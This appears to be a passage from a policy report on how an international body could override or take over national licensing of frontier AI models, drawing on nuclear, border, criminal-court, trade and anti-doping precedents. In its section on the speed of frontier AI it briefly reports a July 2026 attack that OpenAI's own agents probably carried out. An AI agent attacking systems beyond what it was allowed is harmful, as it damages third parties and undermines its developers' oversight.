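| Replace one decision | The international body suspends it or adds conditions | Legal force in the home state and, for conditions, access to the model |
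| Take over licensing | The international body decides on it and on later applications | The regulator's files, permanent staff, money and legal force in the home state |
| Stop recognising licences | It stays in force at home but other countries ignore it | Governments willing to block the model or restrict trade |

Instructions, replacement and takeover are overrides. Help and non-recognition leave the licence in force in the home state.

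Help from the international body suits a regulator that was willing to test a model but lacked the staff or access to do so. However, people will keep using a model nobody has examined properly while the visiting experts finish the tests. The offer of help should therefore set a date by which the regulator must complete its review or suspend the licence.

An instruction to the national regulator keeps it responsible and requires no foreign officials in the country. Binational trade panels work this way when they send a decision back to the agency that made it. But if a ministry dictated the original approval, it can dictate the next one. The developer may also sue if national law gives the regulator no right to reopen a valid licence. Member states could avoid that by stating in every licence that a finding of failure is a ground for suspending it.

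To replace a national decision, the international body would only have to suspend the licence until the home state completes a proper review, because the finding then lapses under the illustrative clause. Suspending a licence takes much less expertise than granting one, since the body has to show only that nobody checked the model properly, not that the model is dangerous. To let the model go ahead under its own conditions, the body would have to test the model itself.

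One finding of failure should not be enough for a takeover, since a regulator that mishandles one model may handle the next competently. Repeated findings, or a request from the home state, would be better grounds. The body would also need enough work to keep a permanent staff busy. A country with two applications a year would not provide it, so takeovers would be more practical if the body already licensed models for several countries that had chosen not to do it themselves.

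### Radioactive materials in the United States

For more than sixty years, the US federal government has handed some nuclear licensing to states while keeping the right to take it back. Under section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can let a state license certain radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and research, but the NRC keeps control of nuclear power plants. The state must show that its programme protects public health and is compatible with the federal one. Connecticut became the fortieth "agreement state" in September 2025 (NRC, 2025), and in May 2026 the NRC was reviewing a bid from Indiana.

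When states receive regulatory power, they accept that they may lose it. Idaho's 1966 agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, allowed the commission to suspend or terminate the arrangement, after notice and a chance for a hearing, if public health and safety required it. Countries could give the same consent in an AI treaty, before any dispute over a particular model or company.

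The NRC reviews each programme every one to five years, depending on its performance, according to NRC's *Annual Report on National Materials Program Performance for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The review teams include experts from other states, and the NRC's own licensing work goes through the same reviews. A board of senior NRC managers and a representative of the agreement states then discusses the results. The mildest response to a weak programme is monitoring through periodic telephone calls. Heightened oversight adds a written improvement plan, and probation adds a notice to the governor, a press release and more frequent contact. The next steps are suspension and termination, which, like probation, require the commissioners' approval. In fiscal year 2024 Arkansas, Mississippi, New York and Washington were under heightened oversight, and no state was on probation.

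By the end of 2023 the NRC had used probation only twice. It placed Georgia on probation in August 2013 (NRC 2013), five years after it began monitoring the state, and lifted the probation a year later. Mississippi's probation lasted from September 2022 to December 2023 (NRC 2023).

Mississippi's programme had nearly collapsed. In November 2021 its director, the leader of its materials team and two inspectors resigned or retired. The following year it had filled 11 of its 18 posts and had one fully qualified materials inspector, according to Mississippi Agreement State Program's *Being on "NRC Probation"*, a 2025 conference presentation. By 2025 it had filled 25 of 26 posts, and reviewers again found the programme adequate and compatible. The changes included a 25 percent rise in licence holders' fees. The director, Ron Rogers, listed the idea that the NRC will fix a state's problems as a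 myth about the process.

Washington has recovered more slowly. It came under heightened oversight in 2022 and remained there after an April 2025 review. Its radiation office had eight new supervisors between 2018 and 2024 and paid its specialists about 35 percent less than the industry standard. Jill Wood, who runs the office, told the same conference that time spent with the NRC leaves less time for the work itself, and that the pressure of oversight can drive staff away. An AI regulator short of evaluators would have the same difficulty, since the people answering the international body's questions would be the ones who should be testing models.

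The NRC has been far more reluctant to take licensing away from a state that wants to keep it. *Nuclear Regulation* (1993), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the NRC had never revoked or suspended an agreement, and there is no sign that it has done so against a state's will since. Yet at the time of the report, the NRC had been unable to find that five states' programmes protected the public adequately, and thirteen states had not adopted all the federal rules they needed. Nebraska had not met federal requirements for about six years.

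NRC officials told GAO that a formal finding against a state would oblige them to start legal action, which could be long and costly if the state resisted. They also had no written procedure and no plan for staffing a state's programme. State officials knew this, and Maryland's administrator said the NRC would never terminate his state's agreement as long as most of its programme was acceptable. GAO wanted the NRC to be tougher but did not yet recommend revoking any agreement. The NRC had no measurements showing that its own licensing was better than that of the weak states. The EU's added-value condition requires a similar comparison, which would be especially difficult for an international AI body because it would begin with no licensing record.

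The NRC has since written the missing procedures. NRC's *Suspension of a Section 274b. Agreement* (2011) allows suspension when, among other grounds, a state "has refused or is unable" to correct an incompatible programme, wording very close to the ICC's test. The state gets notice and 30 days to ask for a hearing. The commissioners can hold the hearing themselves or appoint a three-member board, which includes the head of the agreement states' association. If they suspend the agreement, NRC staff collect the licence files and meet the licence holders to explain the new rules and fees. The NRC prefers suspension to termination where the state is committed to improvement and its problems look temporary.

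Takeovers have gone smoothly when the state asked for them. In 1987 the NRC rated Idaho's programme adequate although it had no qualified full-time staff, and the legislature continued to underfund it. In February 1991 the NRC demanded a report on the programme's status within 48 hours. Governor Cecil Andrus wrote on 25 March to return the agreement, citing severe budget constraints, and federal authority resumed on 26 April. Existing state licences became federal ones, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Agreement, Idaho* (1991), so hospitals and companies did not have to reapply to keep operating.

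States can also hand back one function and keep the rest. In 1996, Iowa, North Dakota and Utah handed back the approval of sealed radioactive sources and the devices that contain them. Georgia asked to do the same in 2013, and New York did so in 2023. An AI regulator might similarly keep its licensing powers but give up biological testing, for which few countries have the specialists.

Idaho's transfer took a month because the NRC already had regional offices, fee schedules and thousands of its own licence holders. It also needed to know who held licences in the state. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Agreement State Program* recommended guidance on what information the agency would need if a state could no longer do its job. In an emergency, under the NRC's draft procedure *Emergency Suspension of a Section 274b. Agreement* (2020), the agency would use a national database of the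 most dangerous radioactive sources if a state could not supply a list. An international AI body would need a register of licensed models, their developers and the data centres that run them, and would have to compile it while relations with the home state were still good.

### The border of a country that cannot or will not guard it

Federal law binds American states, whereas members of the European Union are sovereign. Most of them, however, have abolished routine passport checks with one another, creating the Schengen area. One country's badly guarded outer border therefore affects all the others, much as one country's carelessly granted AI licence would.

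Frontex, the European Union's border agency, supports national border guards and carries out measures when a border needs urgent action. Article 42 of Regulation 2019/1896 covers a border so badly controlled that it puts the whole Schengen area at risk. It applies if the member state has ignored measures that the agency's board required, or if the state is under exceptional pressure and either has not asked for enough help or is not acting on the help it was offered. This test is fairly close to "unwilling or unable", but it depends on the state's conduct and does not require proof of motive.

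The Council of national ministers decides, on a proposal from the Commission, what Frontex should do, and the member state must cooperate. The Commission had wanted to make this decision itself, but a 2019 negotiating text of the Council of the EU returned it to the ministers, as under the previous regulation. Governments were evidently willing to create a power to intervene in one another's countries as long as they controlled its use.

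If the member state neither complies nor cooperates within 30 days, the Commission can start a procedure under which other countries may bring back checks at their internal borders. The other countries then protect themselves as well as they can, and the country that refused loses some of the benefit of open borders. Frontex does not go in without the host country's consent. Its officers generally work under the instructions of the host's border guards, so an operation against the host's wishes would be close to impossible.

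The Council appears never to have used Article 42 or the similar article that preceded it. In 2021 Poland declined to have Frontex officers patrol its border with Belarus, and the Council did not order it to accept them. An earlier episode suggests that the threat of exclusion can work. In late 2015, before either article existed, Greece accepted more Frontex officers after other governments openly discussed suspending it from Schengen. The following May, the Council still recommended that five countries keep temporary border checks, citing weaknesses in Greece's control of its border.

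Greece gave way because it valued its Schengen membership, was under great strain and needed the help. An AI treaty would need to offer home states something they would be equally sorry to lose.

### Certifying states instead of overruling them

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes offering countries access to trade. It also proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards, leaving individual companies and models to national regulators. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems built under direct state authority.

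Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. After some lead time, a country could keep its own certificate only if its laws contained these bans. Governments usually avoid imposing sanctions because each wants the others to bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that declined to enforce the bans would risk being cut off itself, and governments could avoid enforcing them only by acting together.

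The scheme borrows from the regimes for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Because national regulators would deal with the companies, governments would have less reason to fear that international inspectors would take trade secrets. Countries with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later.

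The main advantage of withdrawing a country's certificate is that it does not require that country's cooperation. The body's members change their own customs rules, so the body does not have to enter a data centre or win a case in a foreign court.

But a certificate covers a whole country, whereas the illustrative clause applies to one decision about one model. If a single bad licence cost a country its certificate, thousands of companies that had never built a frontier model would suffer. Governments would hesitate to withdraw a certificate from any important trading partner, much as the NRC hesitated to terminate agreements. A graded response would be easier to use. Members could first refuse to recognise the disputed licence, then refuse all new licences from that regulator, and withdraw the certificate only if the home state continued to ignore findings.

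The import ban would also be hard to apply. A chatbot has an identifiable developer, but a car may contain software that engineers wrote with the help of a foreign model, and customs officers could not detect this. A ban limited to AI models and services sold as such would cover fewer products but be much more practical. A country that lost its certificate could complain that the ban broke world trade rules. With the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body still unable to hear appeals, the dispute might never reach a final ruling.

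### When the home state refuses

An unable government may be glad to hand over its licensing, as Idaho was, because the work is expensive and someone else will pay for part of it. An unwilling government wanted the model approved, and it controls almost everything a takeover would need. The data centre is on its territory and uses its power grid, the developer's employees must obey its laws, and only its police can enter the building. If it told the developer to ignore a suspension, foreign officials could do little except publicize it.

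The ICC has always depended on governments to arrest suspects and hand over evidence, because it has no police force. The Philippines surrendered its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, after his successor had fallen out with his family. Mongolia, a member of the court, hosted Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Governments' cooperation has often depended on domestic politics and on how much they needed the suspect's country.

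Neither the United States nor China is a member of the International Criminal Court, so neither has a general duty to cooperate with it. The court can still prosecute their citizens for crimes committed in member countries. A licensing body would have more difficulty acting against non-members. It could claim authority over a model that was used or sold in member countries, but the training run, the weights and the staff would still be in the home state. If the United States and China stayed out, the body could override licences only in countries with few frontier models.

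Powerful states can also retaliate. The United States imposed sanctions on ICC judges in 2025, and the court itself was sanctioned in 2026. In a statement published by the ICC, the bureau of its Assembly of States Parties called this escalation a regrettable attempt to impede the court's independent work and asked for the sanctions to be removed immediately. Sanctions can do damage well beyond the country that imposes them, because banks and software companies elsewhere may stop serving the institution for fear of being sanctioned themselves.

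An international AI body would be even more exposed to foreign sanctions. To test frontier models it would need advanced chips, cloud computing and access to the models, and American companies supply much of this. It could hold money in several currencies and own its testing hardware, but it could not supply the models itself. A treaty could oblige members to protect the body's staff and bank accounts from sanctions, but this would help only if members were willing to quarrel with the country imposing them.

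Supporters of a strong international body may object to the comparison with the ICC, because the United States never joined the court but would have chosen to join an AI treaty. Consent does matter, and a government that had ratified the treaty would find it more embarrassing to punish the body for doing its job. But a later government may regard an inherited obligation much as it regards a court it never accepted. Governments can also leave treaties, often with a year's notice or less.

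### What American courts would enforce

A US government that wanted to comply might lack the legal power to do so. The best-known case arose from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members agreed at their meetings how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, the United States could continue to use and under what conditions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that an Environmental Protection Agency rule broke those conditions.

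In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the members' decisions were political commitments between governments, which American judges could not enforce as law. Congress had approved the treaty and put it into a statute but had not approved these later decisions. The court added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court likewise held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without legislation giving it that effect.

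An international suspension would therefore leave a licence valid in American law unless Congress had provided otherwise. Congress could order the Department of Commerce to suspend a licence whenever the international body made a finding of failure. Congress did something similar for the binational trade panels, but those panels apply American law. An order based on an international standard would invite a constitutional challenge from the developer.

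Updating the standards would cause more trouble than the overrides. Experts would often have to revise the annexes to the illustrative clause. Each revision would resemble the decisions in the Montreal case, since the members would adopt it after Congress had approved the treaty. An American agency could adopt each revision through its own rule-making, which would remove most of the legal doubt but take months and expose the revision to lawsuits. The two-thirds Senate vote that American treaties normally require is a bigger obstacle than any of these problems.

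### Chips, cloud services and markets

Outside governments would still have some means of pressure. How much depends on which country is the home state.

Chips offer the strongest leverage over a medium-sized home state. A few governments can cut off a country's supply because the supply chain Belfield described has so few firms. The threat is weak against the United States. Dutch companies make essential machines and Taiwanese factories produce most of the best chips, but American companies design the chips, and the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on American military protection. China already faces American export controls, so a threat to withhold chips would add less pressure than it once would have. China might respond better to an offer to relax the controls in return for opening its regulator's files.

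Export controls also work slowly. Chips already in a data centre keep running, so a ban would hinder the developer's next training run but not the model in dispute. Export controls would be a poor way to enforce a suspension, though the prospect of losing future supplies might deter a government from ignoring a finding.

Cutting off cloud services works faster. When a company runs its model on rented computers in several countries, each of those countries can order cloud providers to stop running it on computers in its territory. But the largest cloud providers are American. If the United States supported a finding against another country's regulator, it could order them to cut off the developer within days. If the finding concerned an American regulator, the United States could tell them to keep serving the developer, and other governments could stop the model only in data centers inside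 their own borders.

Restricting market access is the form of pressure that most governments could use on their own. A large market such as the European Union could refuse to recognise a disputed licence and ban sales of the model it covers. Losing European customers would matter to a company that needed revenue to pay for its next data centre. Unlike withdrawing a certificate, such a ban would not affect other companies from the same country.

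Market pressure works poorly against a model used only inside the company, because there are no foreign sales to ban, as with the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. Governments would have to act against the company's other products, which looks more like punishment and is easier to challenge in court. A sales ban also does not stop a person in the home state from using the model to design a pathogen. If a developer has already published the weights, blocking its trade may deter other developers but cannot recall the model.

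Reciprocity may be the most useful leverage between the United States and China. Each would want the other's dangerous models stopped, and each could expect that if it ignored a finding against its own regulator, the other would ignore the next one. This works only while each government values the other's restraint more than the model in dispute. It would be weakest for a model expected to give a decisive military advantage, and the treaty's drafters would probably have to assume that neither government would give up such a model on an international body's orders.

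## Whether a takeover could happen in time

Even if the home state were willing to comply, an override would come too late if the developer had released the model, and perhaps its successor, before the international body found that national licensing had failed. A takeover would take even longer, because the body would then have to collect files and find evaluators. The federal government took over Idaho's nuclear licensing in a month, but the governor had requested it and a large federal regulator already existed.

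### How long the court takes

The ICC has the longest record of deciding whether states are inactive, unwilling or unable. The table counts the days from a government's first request or challenge to the appeal judgment. The dates come from the ICC's *Alleged crimes against humanity and war crimes committed in Afghanistan*, its *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of the Philippines* (2023) and, for Venezuela, its *Judgment of the Appeals Chamber* (2024). The Gaddafi dates come from International Justice Monitor and an ICC press release (2014).

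| Dispute | Request or challenge | Days until the Prosecutor went to the judges | Days until the first ruling | Days on appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 26 March 2020 | 550 | 399 | 155 | 1,104 (36 months) |
| Philippines | 10 November 2021 | 226 | 216 | 173 | 615 (20 months) |
| Venezuela | 16 April 2022 | 202 | 235 | 248 | 685 (22 months) |
| Gaddafi (Libya) | 1 May 2012 | Not applicable | 395 | 355 | 750 (25 months) |

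The first three were deferral disputes under Article 18, which begin with a request to the Prosecutor. Libya's challenge over Gaddafi went straight to the judges.

Afghanistan made the first deferral request the court had ever received, at the start of the pandemic. The government's letter of 26 March 2020 also asked for time until 12 June to supply its supporting material (ICC, 2020). The Prosecutor wanted more information in September and was still reporting to the judges on the request the following April (ICC, 2021). Lawyers for victims then asked the judges to set a deadline. The judges refused in the ICC's *Decision regarding applications related to the Prosecution’s Notification* (2021), holding that the statute lets the Prosecutor alone decide when and how to review such a request. They added that member states could amend the statute to give judges more control. By then the Taliban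 had overthrown the government that made the request, and the Prosecutor went to the judges 24 days after the decision.

Venezuela complained about the same gap and also lost, because Article 18 sets no time limit for the Prosecutor's application. The one-month deadline applies only to states, and the article provides only that an appeal "may be heard on an expedited basis" (*Rome Statute Art. 18*). The ICC Office of the Prosecutor invites, but does not require, states to answer its questions promptly.

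Paperwork took up much of the remaining time. The Philippines sent documents over more than three months, filed further observations in September 2022 and waited four more months for a ruling. Venezuela supplied so much material in Spanish that the judges told it to translate only the essential documents. An AI treaty could save some of this time by specifying the language and format of a regulator's file in advance.

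The judges also spent these months on the easier part of the test, which is whether the country had acted. The ICC's *Situation in the Republic of the Philippines* (2023) explains that they found the Philippines inactive over the relevant crimes and did not go on to consider whether it was willing and able. A panel deciding whether an AI regulator had cut a review short would also have to answer the harder question of whether the regulator was willing and able.

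The totals overstate the delay. The Philippines asked the appeal judges to freeze the first ruling while they considered the case, but the judges refused, so investigators could resume work after 442 days instead of 615. Even so, the national authorities handled the matter alone for more than fourteen months, because the Prosecutor had suspended the investigation when the deferral request arrived. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, the model would stay on sale while international inspectors waited.

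The court has not become much faster since. Njeem's challenge reached the judges on 30 April 2026, and the deadline for further material is 29 January 2027, nine months later (ICC).

### How fast frontier AI moves

Developers replace their models much faster than that. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September. At that interval, a developer would release seven more models during a procedure as long as the Philippine one. Some would be modest updates, but the model in dispute would be long out of date.

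Training runs are also short by comparison. Companies seldom disclose how long theirs last, but DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 57 days if the chips never stopped. Larger runs may take several months, still far less time than any of the court's four disputes.

Incidents can be over in days. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. No international procedure could have stopped this attack, because for a week afterwards nobody had publicly identified whose agents were responsible.

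Capabilities also change while a procedure runs. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every *d* months, then over a procedure of *T* months it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). With the 20 months of the Philippine dispute and a doubling time of four months, the calculation is

2^(20/4) = 2⁵ = 32.

If the best models could do one working day of work when a complaint arrived, the best models at the time of the final ruling could do 32 working days of work, which is more than six weeks.

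The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over 615 days, the first would mean growth by a factor of about 120 and the second by a factor of about 9. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated 4.2 months using a stricter 80 percent success rate, which would mean a factor of about 27.

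Recent measurements are especially uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its current tasks. It does not appear to have published a figure for the strongest models released since. Also, a model that completes tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous. But even with a factor of 9, the final ruling would describe a very different generation of models.

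A late finding could not protect anybody from the model that prompted the complaint. The regulator could still learn from it what to do differently, and several such findings could justify a takeover.

### Labour complaints at single factories

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a much faster procedure that, like complementarity, gives the home state the first chance to act. Under Annex 31-A, the United States can complain that a factory in Mexico is denying its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. Mexico has 10 days to say whether it will review the matter, and 45 days from the request to finish the review. If it declines, or the two governments disagree about the result, the United States can ask for a three-member panel. The panel can seek to inspect the factory, and has 30 days after an inspection to decide.

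The United States can put pressure on the factory from the day it complains by delaying the final settlement of customs accounts for the factory's goods. The goods keep crossing the border, but the importer doesn't know how much it will owe. If the complaint succeeds, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff preferences or impose penalties, and can refuse entry to its goods after repeated violations.

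The first complaint, on 12 May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where workers alleged interference in a vote on their union contract. The two governments agreed on a remedy on 8 July, 57 days later. The workers rejected the old contract in August and elected an independent union the following February. By early 2025 the United States had used the procedure more than thirty times, mostly without a panel. The first panel took much longer, ruling in April 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over a June 2023 complaint about a mine in Zacatecas.

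These deadlines are evidence that a government can review one factory in six weeks when its exporters stand to lose money. They are weaker evidence of what the United States would accept for itself, because Mexico can complain about an American factory only if the factory is already under an enforced order of the US National Labor Relations Board. The procedure therefore applies almost entirely to factories in Mexico, whereas an AI treaty would often have to apply to companies in the United States.

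The customs measure would also be hard to copy. Importers can pay overdue duties at the end of a dispute, and the delay has done no lasting harm to the public. The nearest equivalent for AI would let a developer sell the disputed model but would withhold the revenue until a panel ruled. This would give the home state a reason to hurry, but people could keep using a dangerous model in the meantime.

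### Treating silence as a decision

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees the national organisations that test athletes and decide whether they have broken the rules. When a national organisation fails to decide a case, WADA can set a reasonable deadline under Article 13.3 of the World Anti-Doping Code. If the organisation misses it, WADA may appeal directly to the Court of Arbitration for Sport as though the organisation had cleared the athlete. If the court finds a violation and considers that WADA acted reasonably, the national organisation must pay WADA's legal costs.

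The ICC's judges had to establish through the Katanga litigation that a state cannot block them by doing nothing. The anti-doping rule states the same principle in one sentence and removes the need to prove why the national body was silent. For AI licences, such a rule would be most useful after approval. If a regulator received serious new evidence about a model already in use, the treaty could give it 14 days to reassess the licence. The treaty could treat a missed deadline as a decision to leave the licence in force, which another state could challenge immediately. The rule would matter less for new applications, since a developer that must wait for permission cannot benefit from the regulator's silence.

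Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva's case shows what such a rule can achieve. She gave a sample on 25 December 2021, when she was 15, and a laboratory reported during the Beijing Olympics in February that it contained a banned heart drug. The Russian anti-doping agency suspended her, then lifted the suspension. Arbitrators let her compete, partly because keeping her out could have done her irreparable harm. The Russian authorities had not decided her case by November, when WADA's deadline passed, and WADA took it to the arbitration court. A Russian tribunal ruled within about two months and found that she bore no fault. WADA appealed, and on 29 January 2024 the court banned her for four years.

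The deadline therefore produced a quick national decision, but the final ruling came 25 months after the sample, as long as the Gaddafi challenge took. The arbitrators' interim decision mattered more than either because it determined who skated in Beijing. Officials could later correct the team event results and reassign the medals, but an international body could not reverse the release of a model's weights in the same way.

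### Emergency suspension and preserving evidence

US law lets the NRC hand some nuclear licensing to states and take the power back at once in an emergency. The NRC must notify the governor but need not hold a hearing first. It must conclude that radioactive material is creating a danger that requires immediate action, and that the state has failed to take the necessary steps within a reasonable time. The NRC may keep this power only as long as the emergency lasts, and may use it only as needed to contain the danger.

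The NRC does not appear to have used this power, so its speed is untested. But an AI treaty should copy its limits, because a government is more likely to accept an emergency power that expires by itself and cannot turn into a permanent takeover. "Reasonable time" would have to mean hours in some cases. The power would suit a continuing danger, such as a model on public sale whose safeguards have stopped working, but it would do little against an attack like July's, which was over before anyone had traced it.

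The ICC has a more modest interim power to preserve evidence. While it is deferring to a state's investigation, the Prosecutor can, in exceptional cases, ask the judges for permission to take investigative steps if there is a unique opportunity to obtain important evidence or a significant risk of losing it (*Rome Statute Art. 18*).

Later events in Afghanistan illustrate why that matters. In 2022 the judges allowed the investigation to resume, having concluded that any cases the former government was pursuing covered at most a "very limited fraction" of the court's own, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). On 12 November 2026 a Pre-Trial Chamber closed the original investigation. ABC Color's *La CPI cierra expediente sobre Afganistán* (2026) reported that the judges cited serious obstacles to obtaining evidence, which had grown over time, since some of the alleged crimes dated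 from 2003. The deferral dispute was only one cause of the delay. The court had also taken more than two years to authorise the investigation, and prosecutors had later given priority to other suspects.

In AI, the evidence could disappear much sooner. A developer may modify a model every few weeks and delete internal versions. The treaty could therefore require that, as soon as anyone files a complaint, the developer keep the exact version the regulator approved and the logs of its use. This would cost the developer little more than storage. An independent judge would not need to approve the order, because keeping a copy does not stop the developer from selling the model. However, the order would not protect anyone in the meantime.

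### A timetable for the eleven-day licence

An interim stop would protect people by temporarily barring training or release while the international body considers a finding of failure. The licence granted in eleven days shows how much difference this could make, assuming that the ministry ordered the approval when the evaluators had finished half their tests, and that the home state had to notify the other members on the day it granted the licence, listing the tests completed.

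The dates in the table are illustrative, but the 45 days for a second national review and the 30 days for a panel come from the labour procedure. Another state objects on day 14, and three judges on duty have two days to decide whether to order a stop. If the home state does not complete a proper review, a panel forms within a week, and the home state has ten days to carry out the panel's ruling. The last column adds a rule that a licence takes effect only 14 days after notification.

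| Step | No interim stop | Interim stop | Waiting period and interim stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator grants the licence | Day 11 | Day 11 | Day 11 |
| Developer may release the model | Day 11 | Day 11 | Day 25, if nobody objects |
| Another state objects | Day 14 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Judges order a stop | Never | Day 16 | Day 16 |
| Deadline for a second national review | Day 59 | Day 59 | Day 59 |
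| Panel rules | Day 96 | Day 96 | Day 96 |
| Home state must comply | Day 106 | Day 106 | Day 106 |
| Days in public use before a stop or ruling takes effect | 95 | 5 | 0 |

At the speed of the Philippine dispute, the final ruling would come on day 629. Without an interim stop, the model would be in public use for more than three months even with the faster deadlines, and the home state would have no reason to finish its second review before day 59. A stop would lead the developer to press the regulator to complete the remaining tests as soon as possible, and the finding would lapse once the regulator had completed them properly.

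In the version of the example where the regulator had tested the model thoroughly, it could send its file to the duty judges on day 15, and they should refuse to order a stop. The regulator with four staff and no access would need to borrow evaluators, so a stop might last several weeks. In the country without a licensing law, nobody would have to notify the other members, and no national authority could enforce a stop even if the government wanted to obey. Shorter deadlines would achieve nothing there until the country passed a law.

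A 57-day training run that started on day 11 would finish on day 68, four weeks before the panel's ruling. Stopping it on day 16 would leave expensive chips idle unless the developer used them for other work, but the run could resume later because developers regularly save their progress. If a developer publishes a model's weights, even the five days in the middle column are too long, because other people would already have copies.

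### What a wrongful stop would cost

Stops would sometimes delay a good model. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps customers to a rival. Others would lose too, such as hospitals waiting for a better diagnostic tool, or security teams that wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in their software before attackers did.

Suppose that stopping a model for a month costs its developer and users $200 million, and that the disaster other states fear would cost $10 billion. If *p* is the probability that a month on the market causes a disaster that the stop would have prevented, the stop is worthwhile when

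*p* × $10 billion > $200 million,

or when *p* is above 2 percent. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000.

This arithmetic supports stopping models on quite weak suspicions, but no institution could work that way for long. At the 2 percent threshold, 49 out of 50 stops would delay a model that would have done no harm. Governments would see those 49 delays but could seldom identify the one stop that prevented harm. Nobody can estimate *p* to within a few percentage points, so a rule that depended on it would let judges decide almost anything.

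A better rule would have the duty judges order a stop when there is clear evidence of a missing assessment. They could check from a file in two days whether the regulator had completed the tests in Annex B, and would not have to predict a disaster. Stops would be less common, and a developer whose model turned out to be harmless could still see why the judges had intervened. Like the illustrative clause, this test would miss a dangerous model that had passed every required assessment.

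The treaty could limit the damage in other ways. A stop could expire after 30 days unless the judges renewed it. It could cover only new customers, or only the capability that the regulator had failed to test. A state that made frivolous objections could lose the right to object for a year, which would discourage governments from using complaints to hold back a rival's developers. After a wrongful stop, the developer could receive a fixed payment towards its costs. This is more realistic than full compensation, because a body that risked paying $200 million for one mistake would probably never order a stop.

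### Pressure on the judges

Judges with two days to rule on a company's most valuable product would face intense pressure from its home state. The closure of part of the International Criminal Court's Afghanistan investigation, which had covered alleged crimes by American forces, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether such pressure has worked. The closure came after the United States had sanctioned the court as an institution, partly because of that investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026).

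There is no evidence that the sanctions influenced the judges. Prosecutors had not pursued the allegations against American troops since 2021, and the judges closed the case because the prosecutors had not shown they could investigate it effectively. But the procedure makes this explanation harder to accept. In *Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyers Priya Urs and Miles Jackson objected that the judges acted while appeals against their earlier decisions were pending. The judges also relied on a regulation that, as Urs and Jackson read it, lets them close the record only after the Prosecutor has decided that no further work is likely. The Prosecutor had not publicly made such a decision, and has sought to appeal.

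Clear rules would make it easier to defend an honest decision on an AI model. The treaty could require that the duty judges be chosen by lot for each case, issue one unsigned ruling and publish their reasons. It could also suspend a licence automatically if the home state's own notice showed that a required test was missing. Nobody would have to order the suspension, so there would be no judge to threaten. Home states could respond by listing tests that had never taken place, but a false notice would be easier to prove than a bad motive, and few officials would want to sign one.

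### A waiting period before a licence takes effect

The timetable's last column raises the question of whether every licence should wait for international objections. Other fields have similar delays. Since the 1970s, American law has required companies planning large mergers to notify the government and normally wait 30 days before completing them. European public authorities must usually wait at least ten days after choosing the winner of a large contract before signing it. If a losing bidder challenges the choice in time, the authority cannot sign until the reviewing body has ruled.

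A 14-day wait has legal advantages over an interim stop. The home state would write it into the licence, so a developer that released its model early would break national law. No American court would have to decide whether an international order was binding. Postponing a release is also easier than withdrawing a product that millions of people have started to use.

However, a waiting period would delay every developer, including those whose licences nobody objects to. Two weeks is a sixth of the interval between Claude Fable 5 and its successor, and developers in countries outside the treaty would not have to wait. The treaty could limit the delay by exempting urgent security fixes and updates that add no significant capability. The home state could also report each test as its evaluators completed it, so that foreign governments could read most of the file before the decision.

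Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint because a missed deadline would mean automatic permission, and this criticism partly applies here. The licence would take effect if nobody objected within 14 days, even if nobody had read the notice. This is less serious than in the national procedure, because a regulator would already have approved the model. Still, most governments have few people who could assess a frontier model, so the international body's staff should check every notice for missing tests and be able to object themselves.

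Objectors could not repeat a regulator's evaluations in fourteen days, so they would have to rely on the file, which is enough to test the regulator's process.

The case for waiting is strongest for publishing weights, which nobody can undo, and for the first release of a model above the threshold. It is also strong for training runs, where the delay would cause little disruption. Developers plan large runs months ahead and could apply early enough for the 14 days to pass while they were still preparing the data and chips. Internal use is more difficult, because a company's staff start using a model in small ways during training, and it would be hard to say when the waiting period should begin.
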